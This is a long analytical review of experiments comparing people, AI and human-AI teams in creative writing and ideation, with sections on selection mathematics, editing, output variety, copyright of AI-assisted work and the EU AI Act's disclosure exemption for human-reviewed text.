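| Boussioux and colleagues | Crowd against a researcher prompting GPT-4 (business ideas) | Novelty: crowd 3.51, GPT-4 3.23 or 3.47 depending on the prompting | No, unless fresh sessions count as AI alone |
| Ju and Aral | Human pairs against people with an AI agent (advertisements) | With AI: more ads per person, better text, worse images; similar results on X | No |
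| Luan and colleagues | One GPT-4, two kinds of GPT-4 pair, human pairs (solutions to problems) | AI pairs beat human pairs for creativity on all three problems | No |

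## Which kinds of human involvement improve AI creative output?

A person working with an AI can supply the idea, direct the AI while it works, choose among its drafts or edit the result. Experiments that compare people using AI with AI alone usually mix several of these roles, so the average result can be disappointing even if one role helps. A program can also fill each of these roles, so the person adds something only if the work turns out better than it would with a program in the same role.

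### Supplying the idea

In Li and colleagues' story chains, people took one kind of step and GPT-4 Turbo did the rest, which comes close to testing one human role at a time. None of these arrangements differed significantly from AI alone in creativity, but how much the stories varied in meaning depended heavily on which step people took.

| What people did | Variety of the stories |
|---|---|
| Nothing (AI alone) | 0.19 |
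| Reviewed drafts | 0.21 |
| Wrote the first draft | 0.28 |
| Planned the story | 0.36 |
| Revised drafts | 0.40 |
| Everything | 0.53 |

(One passage in the paper gives the 0.40 to reviewing, but the other results show that it belongs to revising.)

First drafts were about equally varied whether people had planned them or written them from an AI's plan. After two rounds of AI review and revision, the stories people had planned lost 0.04 of their variety, and those people had drafted from an AI's plan lost 0.08. Li and colleagues found that AI revisers mostly kept a story's events and changed its wording, so most of a human plot survived. The stories people drafted from an AI's plan already had a plot the AI had chosen.

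A program could supply some of this variety. Li and colleagues first ran GPT-4 Turbo at a fairly low "temperature", a setting that controls how often a model picks less likely words. When they raised the temperature, or gave each copy of the AI a different persona, the stories were more varied than those from the ordinary AI chains but still less varied than those from the human chains. A human planner would face a harder test against an AI planner told to avoid its earlier plots.

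Whether a human idea also makes each story better is less clear. Hosanagar and Ahn (2024), in *Designing human and generative AI collaboration*, asked 285 students to write a 1,000-word story without AI one day and another with ChatGPT 3.5 the next. On the second day, each student worked in one of three ways:

- Under "Human Confirmation", ChatGPT did everything from the idea to the final edit. The student could only accept or reject its work and had instructions not to offer any ideas.
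- Under "Human Creativity", the student came up with the idea and the outline unaided. ChatGPT then drafted and edited the story, with the student accepting or rejecting the results.
- Under "Copilot", the student and ChatGPT worked together at every stage.

Four people rated each story from 1 to 7. After adjusting for how well each group had written on the first day, the Human Confirmation stories scored 0.43 points lower than the Copilot stories (p = 0.007) and 0.27 points lower than the Human Creativity stories (p = 0.079). The evidence for collaborating throughout is stronger than for only supplying the idea, but Hosanagar and Ahn could not distinguish Copilot from Human Creativity.

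The experiment had no AI-only condition, but Human Confirmation comes close to one. If it is a fair substitute, the Copilot students improved on what ChatGPT would have written without their ideas. Human Confirmation stories were also less interesting than the same students' unaided stories (4.72 against 4.96, p = 0.046). Students who had written well on the first day or scored well on a test of verbal creativity did better when they led the early creative work than when they only approved ChatGPT's.

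Hosanagar and Ahn expect the differences between the three arrangements to persist as models improve. That is plausible for variety but doubtful for quality. The students' ideas probably helped because ChatGPT 3.5's own stories were dull, and a better model leaves less room for improvement. Li and colleagues used a stronger model and could not detect a gain in creativity from a human plan.

The two experiments agree on variety. Hosanagar and Ahn measured how similar each story was to the others in its group, with higher numbers meaning more alike. The figure was 0.78 for Human Confirmation, 0.74 for Copilot, 0.71 for Human Creativity and 0.65 for stories written without AI. Individual Human Confirmation stories mixed more genres than stories in the other groups, but ChatGPT led different students to the same mixtures. A magazine that wants twenty different stories from an AI therefore has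 a good reason to get the ideas from twenty people. For a single good story, a person's idea helps only if it is better than the model's.

### Directing the work

Maier, Schneider and Feuerriegel (2026), in *Partnering with Generative AI*, compared several ways for a person to develop an idea with an AI. They asked 486 people to think of a new use for a car feature, such as its cameras or speakers. Some worked alone, and the rest used GPT-4.1 in one of four ways:

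- An ordinary chatbot answered whatever people asked it, and they could copy its ideas.
- An AI that made suggestions offered three alternatives to the person's idea, then three ways to develop the chosen one. The person did the writing.
- An AI that asked questions offered three alternatives based on analogies with other fields, then questioned the person about the one they chose.
- An AI that took the lead turned an idea of no more than ten words into a full proposal, which the person could change before submitting it.

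Four experts from a car manufacturer's innovation department rated the ideas for originality and usefulness. In the table, a higher variety figure means the ideas in a group differed more from one another.

| Arrangement | Quality | Variety | Sense of ownership (1 to 7) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 2.68 | 0.34 | 6.11 |
| Ordinary chatbot | 2.70 | 0.38 | 4.99 |
| AI makes suggestions | 2.78 | 0.33 | 5.24 |
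| AI asks questions | 2.96 | 0.38 | 5.71 |
| AI takes the lead | 3.11 | 0.31 | 5.03 |

Only the AI that asked questions and the AI that took the lead produced significantly better ideas than people working alone. Access to a chatbot made almost no difference, as in Wu and colleagues' meme experiment.

Experts gave the highest ratings to ideas from the arrangement with the least human direction. Maier and colleagues read 20 conversations from each AI group, and in the group where the AI took the lead, 90% of people accepted its version without developing it further. They contributed only an idea of up to ten words. The people who answered questions worked much harder, but experts rated their ideas slightly lower. A rough calculation from the published averages gives p = 0.18 for that gap, so it could easily be chance, but there is no sign that the extra work improved quality.

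The questions helped by making ideas more varied. People who answered them ended up with ideas further from the group's typical starting idea, while people whose AI took the lead moved closer to it. One participant first proposed using car cameras for video calls. After the AI pointed out that the cameras worked in low light and infrared, the participant proposed using them to detect threats to personal safety instead.

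Maier and colleagues think questions work better than suggestions because a finished suggestion leaves people little to add. This may be right, but the two AIs differed in other ways. The AI that asked questions also had knowledge of how car sensors work and instructions to use analogies. A version that made suggestions with the same knowledge would show whether the questions themselves mattered.

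In a second experiment, 640 people proposed products under £40 for students, and students judged the ideas. The AI that asked questions and the AI that took the lead again beat people working alone, by almost the same amount (0.49 and 0.50 standard deviations). Maier and colleagues added an AI that took the lead in several steps instead of one. Its ideas were about as varied as those of people who answered questions (p = 0.40). Some of the variety that seemed to come from human direction in the first experiment may therefore have come from working in stages.

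Ratings of whether students would buy the products differed from the quality ratings. The ideas from questions averaged 2.51 and those from the AI that worked in steps 2.50, compared with 2.34 for people without AI. The AI that took the lead in one step averaged 2.24, although its ideas had scored well for quality. A well-written proposal can evidently impress judges without making them want the product. Maier and colleagues treated this analysis as exploratory, so it needs repeating.

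Neither experiment tested GPT-4.1 alone, so they measure augmentation, not synergy. When the AI took the lead, it may have done well because people gave it good starting ideas, or it might have done just as well with its own.

People can also direct an AI by commenting on its drafts. In Li and colleagues' chains, reviewing was the only human role that added no detectable variety. The stories people reviewed averaged highest for creativity, but the difference from AI alone was not significant. Li and colleagues report that the AI revisers used little of the advice. Reviewers who want to change a story need some way to make the AI act on their criticism, such as rejecting its drafts until it does.

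Chen and Chan (2024), in *Large Language Model in Creative Work*, tested the reverse arrangement, with the AI commenting on the person's work. Experts and non-experts wrote advertisements without AI, with a language model as a "ghostwriter" that drafted the text, or with a language model as a "sounding board" that gave feedback on their drafts. Chen and Chan then ran the advertisements on social media and counted the clicks instead of relying on judges.

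Using the AI as a sounding board improved non-experts' advertisements and closed the gap between them and the experts. Using it as a ghostwriter gave no significant benefit and made the experts' advertisements worse. *Large Language Model in Creative Work* attributes the decline to anchoring, the tendency to stay close to whatever one sees first. *Harnessing Abundance* (2026), which discusses the experiment, adds that people with a ghostwriter revised their drafts less.

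An expert who anchors on an AI draft loses more than a beginner does, because the expert would have written something better without it. This resembles the spoil rate in decision tasks, except that here the AI makes the person's work worse. But once a model writes better first drafts than the expert, staying close to them is no longer a mistake. Chen and Chan had no AI-only condition, so their study doesn't show how close the ghostwriter was to that point.

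A person who writes better than the AI should therefore write the draft, and can use the AI for comments. When the AI writes better, a person's direction helps if it adds knowledge the AI lacks or if the buyer wants many different ideas.

### Choosing among drafts

Selection, where a person picks from the AI's outputs without changing them, is the easiest role to analyse. Suppose an AI writes n drafts whose quality follows a bell curve, and the person scores each draft and keeps the highest-scoring one. Let r be the correlation between the person's scores and the drafts' true quality, so a perfect judge has r = 1 and someone choosing at random has r = 0.

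The derivation takes two steps:

1. As with the best of a batch of slogans, the highest of n scores is on average c(n) standard deviations above the mean, or about 1.54 for ten drafts.
2. Part of a high score is error. A draft that scores one standard deviation above the mean is on average only r standard deviations above it in quality.

Multiplying the two gives

expected gain = r × c(n) standard deviations of quality.

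A person who picks one of ten drafts with r = 0.5 gains 0.5 × 1.54 = 0.77 standard deviations over a random draft. With r = 0.2 the gain is 0.31. Both people seem to help, but an AI could also choose. If an AI judge has r = 0.4, it gains 0.62, so the better human judge adds 0.15 to what the AI would have achieved and the worse one subtracts 0.31. When a person and an AI choose from the same drafts, the person's added value is

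(r of the person − r of the best AI judge) × c(n).

These gains are small. If an AI's slogans have a standard deviation of half a point on a ten-point scale, the better human judge improves on the AI's choice by less than a tenth of a point.

The AI can also read far more drafts than a person can. For 100 drafts, c(n) is about 2.51, so the same AI judge would gain 1.00. A person who reads only ten would need r = 0.65 to match it. The last two rows of the table assume that the AI cuts 100 drafts to ten, that the person then picks one, and that the person's errors are unrelated to the AI's.

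| Who chooses | Drafts | r | Approximate gain over a random draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good human judge | 10 | 0.5 | 0.77 |
| Poor human judge | 10 | 0.2 | 0.31 |
| AI judge | 10 | 0.4 | 0.62 |
| AI judge | 100 | 0.4 | 1.00 |
| AI judge, then good human judge | 100, then 10 | 0.4, then 0.5 | 1.37 |
| AI judge, then poor human judge | 100, then 10 | 0.4, then 0.2 | 0.96 |

Combining the AI's judgment with a good human judge's works much better than using either alone, but combining it with a poor judge's works slightly worse than letting the AI make the final choice. A human judge with r = 0.4, no better than the AI, would still improve the result because the two would make different mistakes. The person adds less if both tend to make the same mistakes.

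The poor judge's opinion still has some value. A program could add the two judges' scores, giving the person's score less than half the weight of the AI's. For ten drafts, this would raise the AI's gain from 0.62 to about 0.67. The harm comes from giving the poor judge the final say, as with the managers in Shoresh and Loewenstein's chess simulation.

#### Selected and unselected poems

The best-known experiments on selection used poems and compared human selection with chance. In 2021, Nils Köbis and Luca Mossink had GPT-2, a forerunner of the models behind ChatGPT, continue the opening lines of human poems. They then took either a random poem or the one people had picked as the best. Readers could tell the random poems from human ones, but could not reliably do so with the selected poems. Jimpei Hitsuwari and colleagues reported a similar benefit for haiku in 2023. Readers rated AI haiku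 that a person had selected as more beautiful than human haiku, and unselected AI haiku as about the same.

A year later, Brian Porter and Edouard Machery skipped selection and used the first poems that ChatGPT 3.5 produced in the style of famous poets. Non-expert readers rated these above the poets' own work. Selection was evidently no longer needed to make AI poems pass as human with such readers, but it may still have improved them. The gain from selection depends on how much the drafts vary in quality, and that variation need not shrink as a model's average draft improves.

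The three experiments can show that r was above zero for the people who chose, but not that a person was needed, because none of them had an AI pick from the same drafts.

#### How good are human judges?

Maier and colleagues' car experiment gives a rough value of r for experts. The average rating of its four experts had a reliability of 0.60, where 1 would mean perfectly consistent. This implies a reliability of about 0.27 for a single expert. The square root of that, about 0.52, is the correlation between one expert's ratings and the average rating of a very large panel of similar experts. One expert choosing from ten ideas would gain about 0.8 standard deviations. Choosing by the average of all four, which has a correlation of 0.77, would gain about 1.2. Asking three more experts may improve the choice more than finding a slightly better one.

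The 0.52 figure is probably too high for someone choosing among one AI's drafts. The experts rated ideas from nearly 500 people in five conditions, and large differences are easier to see than small ones. Ten drafts from the same model may share the same strengths and weaknesses.

The value of r also depends on whose opinion counts as true quality. *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* describes an experiment in which 28 people from leading postgraduate writing programmes and 516 other people with college degrees read pairs of short literary excerpts, one by a person and one by an AI, and chose the better written. The researchers measured agreement with kappa, which is 0 when people agree no more often than chance would predict and 1 when they always agree. When the AI excerpts came from ordinary chatbots, kappa was 0.41 among the trained writers and 0.08 among the general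 readers.

With a kappa of 0.08, two general readers who each favoured the AI about half the time would agree on about 54% of pairs. When readers agree this little, no selector can reliably please each of them, though a good one may still raise the average. Trained writers agreed with one another far more, but they may be poor selectors for the general public, because they preferred the human excerpts by a wide margin while general readers preferred the AI's. An editor with excellent literary judgement could therefore have a low or even negative r for the readers who will buy the book.

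The trained writers' kappa may also overstate how well they would choose among AI drafts. They disliked excerpts with obvious signs of AI writing, so they may have agreed partly because only one excerpt in each pair had those signs. The signs would not help them choose among ten drafts from the same chatbot, because all ten would have them.

The r of 0.4 for the AI judge is only an example, and the figure will vary with the model and the task. A test should give people and AI judges the same drafts and have new readers rate each chosen draft alongside a random one. It should also record how many drafts people read, because the formula assumes they read all ten, and someone who accepts the first draft gains nothing from selection.

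Human selection helps most when the drafts differ a lot in quality, the person knows the intended readers' taste, and the available AI judges miss what those readers care about. Human ideas can make selection more useful if they lead to drafts that vary more in quality as well as in content.

### Editing

Professional writers can improve AI prose, at least in the opinion of other professional writers. In *Can AI writing be salvaged?*, Chakrabarty, Laban and Wu (2024) turned paragraphs from published fiction and non-fiction into writing instructions, which they gave to GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 70B. Eighteen professional writers then edited the 1,057 resulting paragraphs without knowing which model had written each one. They made 8,035 edits, about eight per paragraph.

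Most of the edits were small. Replacements made up 74%, deletions 18% and insertions 8%, and by an automatic measure about 70% of the edits other than deletions kept the meaning. The writers labelled each edit with the fault it corrected:

- awkward word choice and phrasing (28%)
- poor sentence structure (20%)
- unnecessary exposition (18%)
- clichés (17%)

The remaining edits dealt with faults such as overwritten prose and a lack of specific detail. The three models had similar faults in similar proportions, and the writers rated the models about equally. Switching among them would not have removed the need for an editor.

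Chakrabarty and colleagues tested whether an AI could do the editing. The AI first marked the problem passages and labelled their faults, then rewrote them, using examples of the writers' edits in both steps. Writers from the project then compared the versions. They generally preferred the writers' edits to the AI's, and the AI's edits to the original text.

The human editors did better than a program doing the same job, which is a stronger test than comparing edited text with an untouched draft. But the judges came from the same group of writers as the editors and may have shared their taste. The AI editor's success also depended partly on people, since it had learned from their edits. Once writers have corrected enough paragraphs, a program can apply some of what they know to any number of new ones.

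Good editors often edit the same text differently. When three of the writers edited the same 50 paragraphs, one averaged 9.4 edits per paragraph and the others 6.0 and 6.3, and the passages they chose to change overlapped only moderately. Chakrabarty and colleagues see this as an advantage, because AI drafts that start out alike become more varied when different people edit them.

Li and colleagues found the same effect on variety with untrained people, but a less certain effect on quality. Among the chains that mixed people and AI, those with human revisers produced the most varied stories but had the lowest average creativity rating, though it was not significantly below that of AI alone. The all-human chains suggest that this is because people often removed parts of the story they received or changed what those parts did, while the AI mostly reworded and elaborated. One human reviser turned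 a draft about a young man asleep on a bench into the story of an AI waking into its first experience, and its creativity rating rose from 3.75 to 5.75. Large changes like this can improve a weak draft, but they can do more harm to a good one.

### Training the faults away

Many of the faults that Chakrabarty's editors corrected may soon no longer need an editor. In the study of literary excerpts, which Chakrabarty also worked on, 28 trained writers and three AI models imitated 50 well-known authors. The writers and models were given the same material, including 20 sample passages, a description of the author's style and a detailed account of what should happen in the excerpt. For 30 living authors, the researchers also fine-tuned GPT-4o (trained it further) on each author's complete works.

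The table shows how often each group of readers chose the AI's excerpt as the better written. The shares for ordinary models are converted from the paper's odds ratios.

| Readers | Ordinary models | Fine-tuned GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Trained writers | about 27% | 58% |
| General readers | about 57% | 70% |

Fine-tuning reversed the trained writers' preference and strengthened that of the general readers. The change was even larger for style, and the trained writers chose the fine-tuned model's excerpt as closer to the author's voice 74% of the time. An AI detector flagged 97% of the excerpts from ordinary models as AI-written, but only 3% of those from the fine-tuned models.

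*Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* traces part of the reversal to clichés. Before fine-tuning, cliché density accounted for about 16% of the link between how detectable an excerpt was as AI and how much the trained writers disliked it. After fine-tuning, the figure was about 1% and not statistically significant. Removing clichés was one of the main things professional editors did for AI text, and here fine-tuning largely did it instead. For a typical author, fine-tuning the model and generating 100,000 words cost $81.

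No condition had a person edit the fine-tuned excerpts, so it is unclear whether an editor would improve them as much as the earlier drafts or find little left to fix. The fine-tuned sample was also small, with one excerpt of at most 450 words for each of the 30 authors. The paper acknowledges that turning such output into a publishable novel would take human steering and editing, and its cost figures exclude that work. Excerpts this short also could not test how much an editor helps by keeping a plot consistent over 300 pages.

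The comparison also could not test the AI's ideas, because both the human and AI writers received a detailed account of the events in a passage that an acclaimed author had already written. The fine-tuned model therefore won because of its prose.

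## What can human oversight add that ratings of quality do not capture?

Most of the creative experiments asked readers how good a single piece of work was. A publisher may also want twenty stories that differ, a copyright it can enforce, customers who like knowing that a person was involved, or someone to catch false statements before publication. A person could be worth having for any of these reasons even where AI alone gets higher ratings. As with quality, though, a fair test would compare the person with an AI system set up to do the same job.

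### How stories can improve and still grow more alike

The best-known evidence on variety comes from Doshi and Hauser (2024), in *Generative AI enhances individual creativity but reduces the collective diversity*. They asked 293 people to write an eight-sentence adventure story for teenagers and young adults, set on the open seas, in the jungle or on another planet. One group wrote unaided. A second group could ask GPT-4 for one three-sentence story idea, and a third for up to five. Participants could not copy and paste the ideas. About 88% of those with access to GPT-4 asked for at least one.

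Another 600 people rated the stories on nine-point scales. The novelty score combined how novel, original and rare a story seemed. The usefulness score combined how well it suited its audience and how likely it was to become a published book. The table shows how the scores differed from those of unaided writers.

| Measure | One AI idea | Up to five AI ideas |
|---|---|---|
| Novelty | +5.4% | +8.1% |
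| Usefulness | +3.7% | +9.0% |
| Similarity to the group's other stories | +0.87 points | +0.72 points |

To measure similarity, Doshi and Hauser used a program that converts each story into an embedding, a list of numbers arranged so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. They compared each story's embedding with the average of all the others in its group, on a scale where 100 means that the two point in exactly the same direction. The increases were less than one point, but the unaided stories spanned only 8.1 points on this scale, so the increases amount to about a tenth of that range. The writers had stayed close to GPT-4's suggestions, as their stories were about four points more similar to its ideas than unaided stories were.

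Stories can improve individually while becoming more alike, because variety is a property of the whole set rather than of any one story. Suppose ten writers each have a different plot that would score 5 out of 9. The AI suggests much the same plot about sunken treasure to all of them, and it would score 6. If six writers take it, the average rises from 5 to 5.6, but 15 of the 45 pairs of stories now share a plot. Each of the six made a sensible choice, and a reader who sees only one story would see no problem. Doshi and Hauser compare this to a social dilemma, in which everyone does what is best for themselves and the group ends up worse off.

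Writers who scored lowest on a word test of creativity gained the most from the AI's ideas, while the most creative gained almost nothing. Even with the ideas, the best stories were no better than what creative people could write unaided.

### Is a person with AI more varied than AI alone?

Doshi and Hauser's study had no AI-only condition. Their result and the loss of variety that Holzner and colleagues found both show what happens when writers start using AI, but neither shows the effect of adding a human partner to an AI system.

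Nguyen, Tschiatschek and colleagues made the missing comparison in *Dynamics of Collective Diversity in Human-AI Co-Creation for Creative Tasks* (2026). Four tasks asked for a creative scientific explanation, such as why the stars might be disappearing one by one, and four asked for a very short story containing three given words. The researchers collected about 50 answers to each task under each of eleven arrangements. They measured variety as the average distance in meaning between two answers to the same task.

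A single AI model working alone produced the largest gain in rated quality and the largest loss of variety. When a person edited the AI's draft, or the AI edited a person's, answers were more varied than those from AI alone but less varied than those from people alone. Answers were more varied when people wrote them from the AI's ideas than when the AI wrote them from people's ideas. This fits Li and colleagues' finding that human revisers, who made the final changes, added more variety than people in any other single role.

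In a smaller follow-up on two of the explanation tasks, Nguyen and colleagues also had three people sort batches of 20 answers by the idea each expressed. One AI-only condition used GPT-5.4, and the other used ten models with personas, such as a crime-novel enthusiast from Washington.

| Who produced the answers | Variety (people alone = 1) | Different ideas in 20 answers |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | 1.00 | 7.5 |
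| GPT-5.4 alone | 0.33 | 1.8 |
| People writing from GPT-5.4's ideas | 0.98 | 7.7 |
| Ten models with personas, alone | 0.95 | 7.2 |
| People writing from those models' ideas | 1.05 | 8.5 |

With one ordinary model, adding a person makes the answers much more varied. GPT-5.4 produced fewer than two distinct ideas in 20 answers, while people who started from its suggestions produced nearly eight. With the mixed group of models, adding a person raised variety by only 0.10, which could be chance with two tasks and 20 answers per batch. A program that switches between models and personas can therefore provide most of the variety that the person contributed. In the main study, personas alone raised the variety of one model's answers by 0.24 to 0.31 on this scale, and adding four more models raised it by another 0.15 to 0.20.

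*Diverse AI Personas Can Mitigate the Homogenization Effect in Human-AI Collaborative Ideation* (2025) extends Doshi and Hauser's experiment by using ten AI personas to produce 300 plots for people to write from. It suggests that the loss of variety may come from giving everybody the same AI help, not from an inherent limit of the technology.

The people in Nguyen and colleagues' follow-up kept nearly all the variety in their writing, while Doshi and Hauser's writers lost some. The form of the AI's ideas may explain the difference. Nguyen and colleagues' models suggested phrases of three to five words, which left most of the work to the writer, whereas the three-sentence summaries in Doshi and Hauser's study already contained a plot.

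A person who rewrites everything the AI produces can restore variety but lose most of the improvement in quality. The results of another of Nguyen and colleagues' experiments with GPT-5.4 imply that answers copied straight from the AI scored about 1.6 times as high for quality as those of people alone, while answers that people wrote from the AI's ideas scored only about 1.1 times as high.

A publisher may not need a person on every item, however. Suppose a share h of a collection is human work and the rest comes from one AI model. If someone picks two items at random, both are human with probability h², both are from the AI with probability (1 − h)², and there is one of each with probability 2h(1 − h). The variety of the collection is therefore

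h² × (variety among human items) + (1 − h)² × (variety among AI items) + 2h(1 − h) × (distance between human and AI items).

In Nguyen and colleagues' figures for GPT-5.4, variety is 1 among human items and 0.33 among AI items, which implies a distance of about 1 between human and AI items. Replacing one item in five with human work raises the variety of an all-AI collection from 0.33 to 0.04 + 0.21 + 0.32 = 0.57, and replacing half raises it to 0.83. The first few human items add the most because each one differs from nearly everything else in the collection.

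Other evidence also suggests that people contribute much more variety than a single model. *Individual Gain, Collective Loss* (2026) cites three studies by Moon, Green and Kushlev in which human essays added roughly two to eight times more to the variety of a collection than GPT-4 essays did. The exception is Shiiku and colleagues' story network, where human-only stories were the least varied (0.823) when averaged over the whole experiment, and AI-only stories were slightly more varied than mixed ones (0.880 against 0.860). The mixed network became more varied over time while the AI network became less varied, and by the final rounds the mixed network was the more varied of the two.

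Shiiku and colleagues' task probably explains much of the difference, because people tended to stay close to the shared starting story. The researchers also measured variety by the words stories shared, so two stories with the same plot could count as different if their wording differed. Embeddings reduce this problem but do not remove it. Li and colleagues found that their AI chains became slightly more varied with each revision, apparently because the AI kept rewording the same plots.

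### Copyright in AI-assisted work

A person can also give a work legal protection that an AI alone cannot. In the United States, copyright requires a human author, so a publisher generally can't use copyright law to stop others from copying a work made by AI alone.

In January 2025 the US Copyright Office published a report on when work made with generative AI can be copyrighted. According to the Office's *Copyright Office Releases Part 2 of Artificial Intelligence Report* (2025), copyright can protect AI output only where a human author "has determined sufficient expressive elements". Sidley's *U.S. Copyright Office Issues Report on Artificial Intelligence and Copyrightability* explains that authors who use AI as a tool keep the copyright in what they create themselves. The table shows how the Office treats different human contributions.

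| Human contribution | Can it support a copyright? | What the copyright covers |
|---|---|---|
| Writing prompts, even many of them | Not by itself | – |
| Choosing one output from several | Not by itself | – |
| Selecting and arranging material into a larger work | Yes, if done creatively | The selection and arrangement, not each AI-made part |
| Modifying the output | Yes, if the changes are creative enough | The person's changes |
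| Supplying a text or drawing that remains recognisable in the output | Yes | The person's own material |

The US Copyright Office used an AI-generated picture of a cat in a robe to test whether writing a prompt gives a person enough control to be the image's author. According to Copyright Alliance's *Summary of the USCO Copyright and AI Report; Part 2*, the image followed the prompt but also contained many things the prompt had not mentioned, including the cat's breed and pose, the clothes under its robe and an out-of-place human hand. The Office concluded that the person had not controlled how the AI turned the words into a picture. It also rejected the argument that repeatedly revising a prompt changes this.

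That argument deserves more sympathy when someone spends days adjusting prompts until a picture matches what they had imagined. The Office answers that this person keeps asking for new attempts without deciding how the system will carry them out. Someone who then repaints the hand has decided how to carry out that part of the picture.

*Thaler v. Perlmutter* tested the opposite extreme, a work with no human author. Stephen Thaler, a computer scientist, applied to register a picture called "A Recent Entrance to Paradise". According to Sterne Kessler's *Cert Denied, but One Thing Is Cert-ain*, he named his AI system, the Creativity Machine, as its only author and himself as the owner. The Copyright Office refused, and a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the refusal in 2025. On 2 March 2026 the Supreme Court declined without comment to hear Thaler's appeal (Bomboy, 2026, *Supreme Court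 denies artificial intelligence authorship claim for artwork copyright*).

That ended Thaler's claim, but the Supreme Court did not rule on whether the appeals court was right. The Court could still take up the question in a later case, according to Morgan Lewis' *US Supreme Court Declines to Consider Whether AI Alone Can Create Copyrighted* (2026). Because Thaler said the machine had worked autonomously, his case gives little guidance on how much a person must contribute to work made jointly with AI.

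Copyright depends on different kinds of human involvement from those that raise quality. Someone who picks the best of ten AI drafts may improve the result considerably and still gain no copyright in it, while someone who rewrites the ending badly may gain a copyright in the new ending. In Hosanagar and Ahn's experiment, the students who could only accept or reject ChatGPT's work would have had a weak claim to their stories. Those who wrote the outline would have had a stronger one if enough of what they wrote survived in the finished text, because copyright protects the expression of an idea and not the idea itself.

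Copyright protection is also partial. If an editor changes a tenth of an AI-written novel, a rival may still be free to copy much of the rest. US copyright does not cover slogans or other short phrases at all, even when a person writes them. Copyright is therefore a strong reason to keep a person involved in a novel or film that the owner hopes to license for decades, but a weak one for an advertisement that will run for a week. Other countries have their own rules.

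### Telling readers about the AI

Raters in several of the creative experiments did not know whether a person or an AI had written a story. Hiding the author is the right way to judge the text, but customers may also care who made it. If they will pay more for work that a person helped to make, the person's involvement adds value even if it leaves the text unchanged.

Doshi and Hauser's experiment gives some evidence that ratings of a story's quality do not capture how much credit readers give its writer. Before evaluators knew about the AI, they rated stories by writers with access to GPT-4's ideas up to 9% higher for usefulness than stories by unaided writers. They then learned which writers had used GPT-4, read the ideas it had given them, and rated how far each story reflected the writer's own ideas and how strong the writer's claim to own it was. Writers who had received AI ideas scored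 at least 25% lower on ownership than unaided writers.

Most evaluators thought that using AI to write stories was ethical and still counted as a creative act. But most also wanted publications to disclose the use of AI, and thought that the people whose work was used to train the models should receive compensation.

Someone who believes a novelist deserves only three-quarters of the credit for a book may still pay full price for it, so a lower ownership score doesn't show that people would pay less. The evaluators also had good reason to give less credit, since the writer had received part of the story from elsewhere. All the stories had human writers, so the 25% measures how much credit a writer loses by using AI. Testing the centaur claim requires comparing work by a person with AI to work by AI alone.

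To measure how much people value human involvement, researchers could show them the same story with one of three labels chosen at random: written by a person, by an AI, or by both. Because the text is the same, any difference in what people offered to pay would come from the label. The premium for adding a person to the AI would be the price with the joint label minus the price with the AI label. Real purchases would be the best test, because people who say they dislike AI writing may buy it anyway if it is cheaper. Even a large premium would last only as long as buyers trusted the label. If publishers claimed human involvement whenever somebody had glanced at the text, people would soon pay no more for the joint label than for the AI one.

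### Checking for falsehood, copying and harm

A reader can enjoy a piece of writing without noticing that it is false. In 2025 several American newspapers carried a summer reading guide that recommended nonexistent books and credited them to real authors. An invented novel can sound as appealing as a real one, so readers might have rated the guide highly.

Finding such faults takes different work from judging style:

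- To find false statements, a reviewer has to list the factual claims and check each one against a source other than the AI.
- To find copying, the reviewer can search for distinctive sentences or images, though a borrowed plot is harder to detect than a borrowed paragraph.
- To prevent harm, the reviewer has to think about people outside the intended audience, such as someone the text wrongly accuses or a reader who might follow dangerous advice.

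Programs can do some of this checking. A program that looked up every title in a library catalogue would have exposed the invented books. People are harder to replace when a check involves telephoning someone or knowing that an apparently harmless detail would identify a private person. A second AI can look for the same problems, but it may miss the ones the first AI missed, just as the Go engines were all vulnerable to the same attack.

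### The European exemption for reviewed text

European law now gives publishers a direct incentive to have people review AI text. Under Article 50(4) of the European Union's AI Act, anyone who uses AI to generate or alter text, and publishes it to inform the public on matters of public interest, must disclose that they used AI. The duty does not apply if a person or company holds editorial responsibility for publishing the text and it has gone through human review or editorial control.

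Article 50 has applied since 2 August 2026, according to Stephenson Harwood's *EU AI Act update*. Reed Smith's *Always read the label* explains that the later deadline of 2 December 2026 is for providers whose AI systems were on the market before August, so it gives publishers no extra time to label their articles.

The European Commission (2026) issued guidelines on Article 50 in July. According to Reed Smith, they require a reviewer with relevant knowledge and professional judgement to examine the substance of the text deliberately, not just look it over quickly. Stephenson Harwood adds that the exemption from labelling lapses if an AI makes material changes after the reviewer has signed off, so a publisher that uses a chatbot to shorten an approved article may have to label it. Addleshaw Goddard points out that the guidelines are not legally binding, and a court could take a different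 view.

The exemption matters less for fiction than for journalism, because an ordinary short story isn't published to inform the public and needs no label under this rule. But under the guidelines, "public interest" includes cultural developments open to public debate, and a text that mixes information with creative elements counts as informative. Under a separate duty, makers of realistic fake images, audio and video must disclose them even in an obviously artistic work, although they may do so in a way that doesn't spoil it.

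The law thus makes a human reviewer valuable to publishers who expect an AI label to deter readers. But it does not guarantee that the review will find errors, since a knowledgeable editor who examines an article carefully and misses one has still met the condition.

### The reverse centaur

The writer Cory Doctorow argues that many human reviewers serve a different purpose. His 2026 book on life after AI defines a "reverse centaur" as an arrangement in which the person has to work as the machine's assistant (quoted in Ethics Unwrapped's *AI Ethics*).

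One of Doctorow's examples is the freelancer behind the summer reading guide. He wrote on his blog, Pluralistic, that the job would once have occupied dozens of writers, editors and fact-checkers, and that nobody could have done it alone without AI. The freelancer was officially the "human in the loop", but Doctorow argues that the workload and deadline made it impossible to do the job well, so the freelancer was really an "accountability sink", Dan Davies's term for someone who absorbs the blame. Doctorow makes the same argument about radiologists who sign off an AI's reading of a scan. *The Reverse Centaur* (Blodgett, 2026) quotes that passage, and Blodgett says the same thing happens in the software industry, where companies hire one person to answer for the output of cheap contractors overseas.

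Arithmetic supports Doctorow's point about workload. Suppose a supplement has 20 lists of 15 items, and each item takes three minutes to check. Checking all 300 takes 15 hours. A freelancer with three hours can check one item in five and, if the errors are spread evenly, will find at most about 20% of them. With twice as many lists and the same three hours, that falls to 10%, even if the freelancer never gets tired or bored.

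Reviewers probably get bored. In Li and colleagues' story chains, people who reviewed AI drafts enjoyed the work less than people who wrote drafts from an AI's plan. When an AI took the lead in Maier and colleagues' car experiment, most people accepted its proposal unchanged. Neither study measured whether people miss more errors as they review more work, but both suggest that having a reviewer is weak evidence that much reviewing takes place.

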